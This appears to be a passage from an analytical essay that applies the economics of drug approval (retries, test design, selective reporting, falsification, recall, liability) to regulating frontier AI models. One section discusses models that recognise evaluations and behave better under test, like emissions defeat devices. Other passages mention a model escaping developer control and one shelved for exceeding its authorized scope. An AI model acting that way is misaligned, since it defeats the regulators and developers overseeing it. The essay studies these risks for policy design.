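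### Hidden retries

The simplest way to raise the false-pass rate is to repeat the test and report only the pass. With a 5% rate, the chance that an unsafe model passes at least one of ten independent tries is

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%.

Safe models nearly always pass within ten tries, so 9.1% of the models that pass would be unsafe, seven times the 1.3% the regulator expects.

If every try costs the full price, retries do not change which firms find it worth starting, because Tetenov's condition is the same for each try. But a firm that finds one try worthwhile will keep trying until it passes. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a firm that can hide failed trials but cannot invent successful ones. The firm's average cost per success is the price of a trial divided by the chance of success. If an evaluation costs $10 million, a pass costs the developer of a safe model about $10.5 million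 on average and the developer of an unsafe one $200 million, and both sums are small compared with a $5 billion prize.

The usual remedy is pre-registration, which requires the firm to record each test before running it. The regulator can then count the attempts and tighten the standard. If it expects ten tries, it can set the false-pass rate for each at 0.5%, which keeps the chance of at least one false pass at 4.9%. Registration also exposed the unpublished antidepressant trials that Kapczynski cites.

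Malladi thinks it fair to describe the FDA process as one in which firms could hide failures until regulators seriously enforced pre-registration, and notes that firms can still choose their samples or stop a trial at the first sign of success. Early stopping is a kind of retry. If there is no real effect, a trial that applies a 5% significance test after each of five equal batches of data will still find one about 14% of the time. So the registration must either fix the trial's size and the rule for ending it, or use evidence scores of the kind Chugg and colleagues describe, which allow for stopping at any time.

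*Certified Safe* proposes something similar for AI. During a model's training, the regulator would set the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. The developer would run the experiments after training, and the regulator would verify them.

Secret retries are harder to prevent in AI than in medicine. Hospitals, patients and outside statisticians all know when a drug trial has taken place, but an AI evaluation can run entirely on the developer's own computers. Carpenter and Ezell warn that developers may never document some of their internal testing. Registration therefore needs to be backed by audits. Suppose a developer with an unsafe model can make up to ten secret tries, and loses its approval if an audit discovers them. At the prices above, audits would have to catch about 84% of developers who retry secretly to make a single honest try the better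 choice. If audits caught only 20%, the regulator would also have to impose a fine of about $6.4 billion.

If the regulator runs the test itself, and only once, it doesn't have to count the developer's tries. The developer can still practise beforehand, so the regulator needs new questions each time and has to keep them out of the data used to train the next model.

One test run can also give a developer several chances to pass. In June 2026 METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, gave three readings of the time horizon (the length of task a model completes half the time) of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR cautioned that the figures were not robust. If an approval rule had set a limit on this measure, the decision could have depended on which reading counted. A developer that can choose among three readings, each with a 5% false-pass rate, has as much as a 15% chance of getting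 an unsafe model through. The rule should specify which reading counts before anyone sees the results.

### Tests that the firm designs

Pre-registration does not help if the firm registers a weak test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much a firm can gain this way without hiding or distorting anything. In its example, a prosecutor chooses what to investigate and must report the full outcome to a judge, who starts with a 30% belief that the defendant is guilty and convicts if that belief reaches 50%.

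If 30 of 100 products are good and the regulator approves any product that is at least 50% likely to be good, a perfect test leads it to approve only the 30 good ones. The firm gets more approvals with a test that every good product passes and that each bad product passes with probability 3/7. On average, 30 good and 30 bad products pass, so a product that passes is exactly 50% likely to be good. The regulator approves all 60, even though it knows that 70 of the 100 products are bad and that the firm designed the test to maximize approvals.

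The regulator gains nothing from this test. Its 50% threshold means that one bad approval cancels one good one, so 30 of each leave it as well off as if it had refused everything. A perfect test would have given it 30 good approvals and no bad ones. The firm gets all the benefit because it makes the test just informative enough to reach the threshold.

A test that lets some bad products pass need not look suspicious. Suppose every bad product has exactly one of seven equally common dangers, and the firm tests perfectly for four of them. Good products always pass, and so do three sevenths of the bad ones. The firm has run an honest test and reported it in full, but it has tested for too few dangers.

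A higher bar recovers much of the loss. If the regulator commits to approving only products that are at least 80% likely to be good, the firm must redesign the test so that bad products pass 10.7% of the time. The regulator then approves 37.5 products per hundred, of which 7.5 are bad, for a net gain of 22.5. At a 95% bar the gain is 28.4. The regulator needs to commit because it would rather approve than refuse a product that has reached 60%. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a committed regulator lowers its bar to keep the firm testing. If evaluations cost almost nothing compared with the prize, as in the AI illustration, a strict bar discourages little testing, and commitment is useful mainly because it lets the regulator be strict.

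Kamenica and Gentzkow's result also suggests that the regulator could get more informative tests by replacing all-or-nothing approval. Under that rule, the firm chooses a test that passes as many bad products as the threshold allows. They show that a firm prefers full disclosure when its payoff rises faster and faster with the regulator's belief that the product is good. Suppose a product's permitted market share equals the square of that belief. The earlier test, which got 60 of 100 products approved at a belief of 50%, now gives the firm 60% × 0.25 = 15% of the market on average. A perfect test gives it 30%, so the firm would choose the perfect test. For an AI model, allowing a small release on moderate evidence and a full release only on very strong evidence would also encourage more informative tests.

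If the regulator writes the test itself, it takes this choice away from the firm, but it must know which dangers to test for. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone knows this for frontier AI. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, tends to cover dangers that people have already imagined. They compare red-teaming to the stress tests that financial institutions ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A regulator's test may therefore have the same gaps as the firm's, but the regulator will not have left them there to suit the firm.

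### Reporting only the best results

A firm can also run a well-designed test many times and report only its best scores. This is the same as hiding retries, except that the regulator expects it and sees a score instead of a pass or a fail. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) finds that the regulator may gain from this selection, depending on the kind of noise in the scores.

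Suppose that a product's score is its true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and that the true quality of good products is 2 higher than that of weak ones. The regulator sets its bar so that 5% of weak products pass. If the firm reports the best of ten scores and the regulator doesn't change the bar, 40% of weak products pass. If the regulator knows about the selection, it can raise the bar until only 5% pass again. The table shows how raising the bar affects good products.

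| Type of noise | Spread of one score | Spread of the best of ten | Good products that pass on one score | Good products that pass on the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (bell-shaped) | 1.00 | 0.59 | 64% | 97% |
| Exponential (long upper tail) | 1.00 | 1.24 | 37% | 32% |

With normal noise, very high scores are so rare that the best of ten varies little, and it measures quality more precisely than one random score does. With exponential noise, the best of ten is less precise because it is sometimes an extreme score. Selection helps the regulator if the noise has a thinner upper tail than the Gumbel distribution, a model of extreme events, and harms the regulator if the tail is thicker.

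A firm may gain little from running extra tests. Di Tillio and colleagues consider a regulator that asks for one result and cannot see how many tests the firm ran. The regulator assumes the firm ran many, so a firm that ran only a few would look worse than it is. If testing is cheap and the noise is normally distributed, the regulator can learn more from this one selected result than from any number of random results that it would have had to pay to review. This approach would suit AI evaluations, which cost little to repeat.

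There are good reasons not to rely on it. The regulator must know the shape of the noise and how the firm selected its results, and must correctly guess how many tests the firm ran. With normal noise, the regulator learns more from the best of ten results than from one random result, but it learns less from a random result among those above some fixed level. *Persuasion bias in science* (Di Tillio and Ottaviani, 2017) likewise finds, in a simple model, that a demanding regulator benefits if the researcher uses private information to decide which patients get the treatment, but loses if the researcher picks subjects who respond well or reports outcomes selectively.

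Real evaluators may not adjust as the theory requires. *Persuasion Bias in Science*, a laboratory experiment based on this work, found that participants playing researchers manipulated samples much as the theory predicted, but those playing evaluators departed significantly from its predictions. The researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate.

In AI tests for dangerous capabilities, the developer wants a low score, which reverses the firm's incentive. It can get one by trying few prompts, giving the model poor tools or stopping early. Averages also matter less when a single success is enough to cause harm. If a model gives usable help with a weapon in one attempt out of a thousand, a test of a hundred attempts will find nothing 90% of the time. The regulator would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a thousand. If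 the regulator does not know how noisy the results are, it is safer for it to draw the questions at random itself and demand every result.

### Falsified results and models that recognize tests

A firm may also change the product during the test. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) starts from the example of car makers that fitted "defeat devices", software that reduced a vehicle's emissions only under test conditions. In the paper's model, the regulator designs the test and the firm can secretly make its product look better than it is, at a cost that rises with the size of the exaggeration.

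Let quality run from −1 to 1, with the true standard at 0, and let approval be worth 1 to the firm. Suppose falsification costs 2 for each unit of exaggeration. If the regulator sets the bar at 0, firms with products between −0.5 and 0 gain by cheating to pass. If it sets the bar at 0.5, a firm with a product at −0.1 would have to pay 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to pass, which is more than approval is worth. A firm with a product at 0.2 would pay only 0.6, so it cheats and passes. The regulator then approves every good product and no bad one, but to do so it has to set the bar above the true standard and tolerate some falsification by firms that deserve approval.

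This no longer works when cheating costs less. If each unit of falsification costs 0.8, a firm whose product is only slightly bad gains by cheating even when the bar is at its maximum of 1. With a product at −0.1, the firm would pay 0.88 for an approval worth 1 and gain 0.12. The regulator's best response is to approve such a product 12% of the time on its honest result, so that the firm gains nothing more by cheating. Some bad products get approved, but fewer than if their firms cheated. If falsification costs nothing and the regulator cannot detect it, the regulator learns nothing from the test.

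Detecting cheating improves a test most when cheating is easy. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that if the regulator can observe the falsification, it can mark a result down by the amount of cheating behind it, which penalizes cheating. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses a simpler version, in which car makers do most emissions tests themselves and the agency checks their data and retests some vehicles.

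In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) model an employer who tests a worker on probation but cannot commit to future tests. A bad worker can imitate a good one at a cost, and they find that the need to deter this limits how intensively the employer can test. A regulator that cannot commit to future tests may face the same limit, since weak firms have more reason to cheat on a test that is about to decide the outcome.

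For AI, the nearest thing to a defeat device is a model that behaves better when it detects a test. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) noted that training might encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, would rank the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that recognizes a test could behave differently in it, but recognition alone does not prove that it does.

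Testing twice, the usual practice, helps little when unsafe models can recognize tests. Suppose 58% of unsafe models recognize tests and always pass, and the rest pass 5% of the time. About 60% of unsafe models then pass one test. If errors were independent, 36% would pass two, but here 58% do, because the models that recognize the first test also recognize the second. A model that passes twice has a 13.9% chance of being unsafe, slightly higher than the 13.7% after one pass, because the second test fails a larger share of the remaining safe models than of the unsafe ones.

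The developer's incentives are different too. A car maker has to write the defeat device and so knows about it, but a developer may accidentally train an AI model that recognizes tests and not find out. The developer then sincerely expects to pass, so neither the cost of the test nor a penalty for fraud deters it. The false pass takes it no money or effort, which is the worst case in Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, and raising the passing standard helps little if the AI model can meet any standard during a test. The regulator has to improve detection by testing in conditions that resemble ordinary use, examining the AI model's internal workings, and comparing its behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release.

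### When the regulator cannot put odds on the product

So far the regulator has known how many models are unsafe and how often safe and unsafe models pass. Malladi's regulator knows only the range of possible products, and it expects Congress, the press and patient groups to judge its decision later, when everyone knows how good the product was. It therefore chooses the rule that minimizes its worst possible mistake.

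If the firm's evidence is worthless, the best rule is partial approval. Let the best possible product be better than the status quo by 1 and the worst be worse by 3. Full approval risks a mistake of 3, and refusal a mistake of 1. Approval for a share y of the market risks 3y if the product is bad and 1 − y if it is good. These are equal at

y = 1 / (1 + 3) = 25%,

where the worst mistake is 0.75. A delay that costs the firm three quarters of its sales works in the same way. Malladi quotes Henry Miller, a former FDA scientist, whose team was ready to recommend a new insulin after four months. His supervisor held it back, because people would say the agency had rushed if anything went wrong later.

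When evidence is costly, the regulator can do better by granting more of the market to firms that show more successes. But if firms can hide their failures, it cannot always tell a good product from one that is cheap to test. Suppose one firm's trials cost $9 million each and succeed 90% of the time, while another's cost $3 million and succeed 30% of the time. Each success costs either firm $10 million on average. If approval is worth the same to both, they will produce the same number of successes under any rule that counts only successes, so requiring more of them cannot separate the firms. Pre-registration can, because it reveals the second firm's failures.

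The drug evidence gives this model little support. Malladi relies on Olson's study of FDA reviews, in which review times varied with the ratio of a firm's research spending to its sales, but not with spending alone. The model predicts a particular direction for this correlation, but the paper calls it positive in one place and negative in another.

Partial approval is also less useful for AI than for drugs. Selling a drug to a quarter of patients does about a quarter of the harm of selling it to all of them. Releasing an AI model to a quarter of its potential users reduces everyday harms in proportion, but not the chance that one determined attacker is among them, unless the regulator can choose who gets access. If the model can escape its developer's control, the number of customers hardly matters. The worst case may also be so bad that the formula sets the approved share close to zero.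 If the worst model does 99 times as much harm as the best does good, the share is 1%.

### What the regulator has to be able to see

Carpenter and Ezell describe six conditions that let approval regulation work for drugs. The product is a definite molecule, and the firms that make it are known. Reviewers know which harms to look for and can attach probabilities to them. Outsiders can see that a firm is testing, developing or selling a product. The industry has few enough firms to watch, and doctors, insurers and hospitals help enforce the rules. They think frontier AI could come to meet these conditions.

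They also set out four ways in which a regulator might decide on incomplete information. Each affects the game differently.

| What the regulator does not see | What happens to the game | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the developer's tests | Ten secret tries raise a 5% false-pass rate to 40% | Registration of every test, with audits |
| Changes made after approval | The pass applies to a model that is no longer in use | New tests after substantial changes |
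| Dangerous behaviour that the tests miss | More tests of the same kind add almost nothing | Tests that the regulator designs, in realistic conditions |
| The developer or the model itself | There is no application to refuse | Detection of unapproved development and release |

The second case depends on what counts as the same model. A drug's molecule is identical for every patient, so regulators can pool the experience of thousands of patients. Developers and customers can fine-tune an AI model, or embed it in software that gives it new tools, and either may change how dangerous it is. An incident with one version is then weaker evidence about the others.

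Daily fine-tuning of the kind Kwon and Casper describe can add up to a large risk. Suppose a model that has passed the better of the two tests has a 1.3% chance of being unsafe. If each later change has a 1% chance of making a safe model unsafe, the risk that the model is unsafe rises to 19% after twenty changes. If the regulator repeats the test after every change, and the errors are independent, the final risk is below 0.1%, but a model that stays safe throughout has a 64% chance of wrongly failing at least one of the twenty tests. Testing after every fifth change reduces the chance of a wrongful failure to 19%, but the risk that the model is unsafe climbs to about 6% between tests.

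A regulator might therefore define a model by its behaviour instead of its history. It could rerun a random part of the original test on the version in use, and require a new application if the results had moved by more than a set amount. This would catch a series of small changes that a rule that considers each change separately would miss, but not a change in behaviour that the original test never measured. The regulator would also need access to the version in use, which is difficult to get when many companies have modified copies of a model whose weights are public. Those companies often know less about the model than its original developer does, so they may be unable to test it properly.

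How much outside evaluators can see matters in every case except that of an unknown developer. An evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model sees one version, on one occasion, and cannot tell how many tests came before. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators embedded within AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. An embedded evaluator could see failed tests and later changes, which would bring the game much closer to the one Carpenter and Ting assumed. But a company that invites evaluators in can limit what they see or ask them to leave, and the evaluators know this when they write their reports. Bank regulators do not depend on invitations. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners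 in 2022, and that banks have to report hundreds of figures every quarter.

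## Withdrawal after release, liability and reputation as partners of the veto

A product can pass its tests and still be unsafe. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) starts from the model in which a firm pays for research and a regulator decides on approval, and adds the period after release. Evidence keeps arriving then, and the firm or the regulator can withdraw the product if the evidence is bad. Society can therefore combine an approval bar with a power of recall and with liability, which makes the firm pay for the harm its product does.

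### How a recall lowers the approval bar

Suppose a drug on sale brings the public a benefit of 1 a year if it is good and does harm of 2 a year if it is bad, as in the painkiller example. Before release, research costs 0.1 a year and patients get nothing. After release, evidence accumulates at no cost, but a bad drug does harm in the meantime.

A planner who counted everyone's gains and losses would recall the drug when the odds that it is good fell to

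(harm / benefit) × (R − 1) / R, where R = ½ × (1 + √(1 + 4r/μ)).

Here r is the planner's discount rate and μ is the speed at which evidence arrives. Let r be 10% a year and μ be 0.32, so a typical year of evidence multiplies a good drug's odds by about 1.4. R is 1.25, and the planner recalls the drug at odds of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, or a probability of 29%. This is far below the two thirds at which the drug breaks even. A drug with a 50% chance of being good does more expected harm than benefit this year, but the planner keeps it on sale because another year may show that it works, and the planner can still recall it if it does not.

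The table gives the planner's limits under the conditions that Henry and colleagues derive.

| Situation | Abandon research at | Approve at | Recall at | Average time a bad drug stays on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall is impossible | 8% | 90% | – | Permanently |
| Recall is free, and evidence arrives as fast as in trials | 7% | 79% | 29% | 7 years |
| Recall is free, and evidence arrives almost three times as fast | 6% | 63% | 15% | 2.5 years |

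If approval is permanent, so is the harm from a mistake, and the planner waits until the drug is 90% likely to be good. Being able to recall the drug limits the loss, so the planner approves at a lower probability. When evidence arrives quickly, the planner approves at 63%, below the break-even point, because the first years on sale work as a further trial. In the second row, the planner eventually recalls every bad drug, but also about one in ten of the good ones.

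A low approval bar is right only if someone monitors the product after release. Henry and colleagues note that the FDA's surveillance of drugs on sale suffers from poor reporting and unreliable data, so a drug regulator has more reason to require trials before approval.

### When undoing a release is costly

In the table, a recall costs nothing. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) instead study a two-period model in which new information appears only after the firm has gone ahead, when undoing the activity is costly. After two companies merge, for example, a competition authority may find it expensive to separate them again.

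Suppose the drug is on sale for two years and everyone learns after the first year whether it is good. If a recall is free, a bad drug does harm only in the first year, and approval is worthwhile when the drug is at least 50% likely to be good. If a recall costs the public 1, the threshold is 60%. If it costs 2 or more, the regulator gains nothing by recalling the drug, and the threshold returns to two thirds. In their 2018 draft, Henry and colleagues reach the same conclusion about oil drilling in sensitive areas and genetically modified organisms, where withdrawal is so costly that prior approval is the natural tool.

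Ottaviani and Wickelgren also ask when a regulator should promise not to review a product again after release. Such a promise can help because a possible recall may discourage a useful launch. Suppose that launching a drug costs a firm 1.4, that the drug earns 0.8 in each of two years, and that it is 70% likely to be good. If the regulator will recall a bad drug after the first year, the firm expects to earn 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.36 and doesn't launch. If the regulator promises not to recall the drug, the firm earns 1.6 and launches, and the public gains 0.2 on average.

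They find that the case for acting after release is stronger if the firm can signal what it privately knows. In the example, a firm that is 90% sure of its drug expects a payoff of 1.52 despite the threat of recall, and launches. A firm that is only 50% sure expects 1.2 and does not launch. The threat therefore screens firms as a costly test does. This works only if the firm has yet to pay the launch cost, and a frontier developer with a finished model has already paid most of it.

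### What liability adds

Henry and colleagues model liability as a yearly charge on a firm whose product is bad. Suppose the firm earns 0.5 a year whether the drug is good or bad, and a good drug also brings 0.5 a year to other people. Left alone, the firm would launch without research and never withdraw.

Under full liability, the firm pays 2.5 a year for a bad drug and so loses 2, as much as the public does. But it gains only half of what the public gains from a good drug, so it is too cautious and withdraws when the chance that the drug is good falls to 44%, instead of 29%. With a charge of 1.5, the firm earns 0.5 or loses 1, half the public's stake in each case, and it withdraws at 29%. But because it has only half the stake, it still does too little research, abandoning some drugs too early and launching the others too early. The best charge is therefore a compromise, and it is always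 below full liability when other people share in the benefits.

A regulator could instead order the recall at 29% and charge nothing. Approval at 79% would then be worth 4.2 to the firm, compared with 2.8 under the charge of 1.5, although the drug leaves the market at the same point. Liability thus discourages research more than a recall order does, and the best combination depends on how much of the benefit goes to people other than the firm:

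- If the firm captures the whole benefit of a good product, full liability achieves the ideal result without a regulator.
- If others receive a modest share, the regulator should set the approval and recall bars at the planner's levels and add some liability. A firm that bears no loss from a bad product would otherwise spend too long trying to get a weak one approved.
- If others receive a large share, the regulator should drop liability and set both bars below the planner's levels, to encourage research.

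The US Supreme Court has ruled that approval does not generally protect drug makers from lawsuits over their warnings (*Wyeth v. Levine*, 2009) but does protect makers of some medical devices (*Riegel v. Medtronic*, 2008). Henry and colleagues argue that approval should protect a firm only when the benefits to others are large. They place aircraft in the middle, where certification is fairly lenient and lawsuits matter a great deal. A 2015 audit found that one manufacturer approved 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft.

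The case for leniency in the group without liability is that research is costly and the firm would otherwise do too little of it. Frontier models seem to belong in that group because they probably bring large benefits to people who do not pay the developer. But evaluations cost little compared with what a frontier developer stands to gain, so a lower approval bar would lead to very little extra testing. The argument for leniency would apply only if liability discouraged companies from training useful models in the first place.

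### Harm that a recall cannot undo

If customers reach an AI model through the developer's own computers, the developer can withdraw it faster than a drug company can clear pharmacy shelves. Anthropic withdrew a model within a day in June. When a model has millions of users, evidence about everyday faults also arrives quickly. For such faults, the last row of the table is the better guide, and a strict bar before release would do more harm than good.

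The argument fails when the harm comes as a single disaster. In Henry and colleagues' main model, a bad product does harm at a steady rate until it leaves the market. In an alternative version, the harm comes as a single event. Liability then gives the firm no reason to withdraw the product afterwards, because the harm has already happened, so the regulator has to force the withdrawal. If a bad product in the two-year example also does a permanent harm of 20 in its first year, the approval threshold rises from 50% to 92%, even with a free recall. With a permanent harm of 198, the threshold is 99%.

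In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason to delay an irreversible decision. Suppose a product has a 70% chance of being good, and that each year on the market a good product yields a benefit of 1 and a bad one a loss of 2. If release is irreversible, releasing the product now has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.2 over two years. If the regulator could wait a year, learn whether the product is good, and release it only if it is, the expected value would be 0.7, so it should wait. But if it could release the product now and recall a bad one after a year at no cost, the expected value would be 0.8, so it should release the product now.

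The case for waiting assumes that knowledge comes with time. If it comes only with use, as Ottaviani and Wickelgren assume, the regulator learns nothing from a year's delay. Both assumptions are partly true of AI. Outside researchers can learn what a withheld model might do by studying similar ones, but some uses appear only when many people have access. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* suggests a middle course. In their model, society should adopt a potentially disastrous technology slowly at first and speed up as it learns that the risk is small. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can be a reason for slower adoption.

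Liability is also limited because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a release is worth $5 billion and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. A developer that expected to pay in full would hold the model back if the chance of disaster exceeded 0.5%. If it could pay only $100 billion before going bankrupt, it would release the model unless the chance exceeded 5%. If the chance were between 0.5% and 5%, the public would want the model withheld, but the threat of a lawsuit would not stop the release. Henry and colleagues cite earlier work by Steven Shavell, which found that liability and prior regulation work better together when those who do harm can escape a lawsuit. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the sum insurers would cover, and they would have to price a risk that nobody has measured.

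A developer cannot recall a model after releasing its weights, because anyone can keep a copy. The first row of the table then applies, and with those stakes the approval bar is 90% instead of 79%. The same model should therefore face a stricter test if its developer wants to publish the weights than if it wants to sell access. A regulator could allow access first and use the evidence from that use to decide on the weights. This would delay open-source developers, and a small one might have no means of running the model for the public in the meantime.

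### Whether approval makes buyers more confident

So far, the firm's earnings have not depended on whether its product is good. Henry and colleagues assume this for cases where buyers cannot follow the evidence, and acknowledge that buyers who could follow it would discipline the firm without a regulator. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, consider what approval does for buyers.

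One extension of the Carpenter-Ting game adds buyers who use one product at a time, learn from experience and switch when another looks better. Because the regulator makes firms test more, approved products are less uncertain as well as better on average. In this model, buyers use regulated products more and move sooner to superior ones, even if they do not mind risk and approval hardly raises average quality. The evidence cited is that state food laws in the United States were associated with higher consumption of the regulated foods. The effect disappears if buyers do not trust the regulator.

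The claim about buyers who do not mind risk is doubtful. Suppose a buyer's present product is worth 0.4 a year, a tested alternative is certainly worth 0.5, and an untested one is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. Over two years, the tested product brings 1.0. The untested one brings an average of 0.5 in the first year. If the buyer then keeps it when it is good and returns to the old product when it is not, the average two-year total is 1.2, so a buyer who does not mind risk prefers the untested product. If a bad first year also does irreversible damage of 0.5, the total falls to 0.95 and the tested product is better. Approval therefore probably raises the confidence of buyers who dislike risk, or for whom one bad experience does lasting damage.

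Firms may want a strict regulator. Carpenter and colleagues do not derive this, because they model the regulator and the buyers separately, but it can follow. Suppose patients buy the painkiller only if they think it is at least 50% likely to work. Without a trial they put the chance at 40%, so neither company sells anything. A drug that passes a trial backed by a credible veto is 75% likely to work, so it sells. The high type would welcome such a regulator if the trial cost less than the new sales brought in. A lenient regulator whose approval left patients' estimate at 45% would not help it, because they still would not buy.

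Unlike these patients, a business can try an AI model on its own work for a few dollars and drop it the next day, so it learns about everyday quality without a regulator's help. The tests in the American proposals concern weapons and cyberattacks, whose victims would mostly be people other than the customer. Someone choosing a model to write software has little reason to pay extra for one that is worse at helping make a toxin. Approval would probably matter more to banks and hospitals, which answer to regulators of their own, and it would reassure them most if it covered security and reliability. Developers that want to sell to them have some reason to welcome strict tests of those qualities, but much less reason to welcome strict tests for catastrophic risk.

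### Models that developers held back on their own

Two developers have held back models in 2026, although no law required approval. In the spring, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber capabilities. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it tended to exceed its authorized scope. If developers hold back models voluntarily, a veto may seem unnecessary.

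In the painkiller example, however, the company needed only a 17% chance that the drug was good to launch it, while the public's bar was 67%. A decision to withhold a product shows only that it fell below the company's own bar. The two bars would be equal if the company lost 1 instead of 0.1 on a bad drug. To replace the veto, reputation and liability would therefore have to make failure ten times as expensive for the company, and how close they come depends on why the companies acted.

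Reputation is a plausible reason for OpenAI. After the Hugging Face breach in July, a second incident with a model known to exceed its instructions would have been far more damaging. Reputation restrains a company that has a good name to lose and expects people to trace the harm to it. It does much less to restrain a struggling company, or one whose model helps an attacker who is never caught. If this is the main explanation, a veto matters most for developers with the least reputation to lose.

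Liability would also have favoured caution, since OpenAI knew of the fault. American courts mostly hold drug companies liable for failing to warn of risks they knew or should have known about. A similar rule for AI would give a developer a strong reason to withhold a model after a bad test. It might also make the developer reluctant to run the test, if ignorance were easier to defend in court. Requiring tests before approval removes that temptation. So even if liability explains these decisions, the veto would still be useful because it forces developers to produce evidence.

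Government pressure explains OpenAI's September decision better than Anthropic's spring one. By September, OpenAI had seen the June export-control directive against Anthropic and had reason to fear similar treatment. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before that directive, although officials may have had private influence earlier. To the extent that pressure explains a withdrawal, the case is evidence for a veto, because the developer was responding to an informal veto. Such restraint might end under an administration that cared less about the risk.

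A model may also be a poor product. Businesses do not want an agent that exceeds its authority, so the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra would have hurt sales as well as safety, and OpenAI could expect a better version soon. This is the most ordinary explanation and the least reassuring, because it covers only faults that annoy customers. It fits Mythos Preview less well, because many customers would pay for a model that is good at finding security flaws, although a restricted release can also suit a company whose model is expensive to run.

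More than one of these explanations could be true, and two cases are not enough to tell them apart. The companies involved also chose to make their decisions public, while outsiders cannot count the models that developers released but a regulator would have refused. A better test of self-restraint would be a case in which a developer that no government was watching held back a very profitable model that was safe for its customers but dangerous to others.
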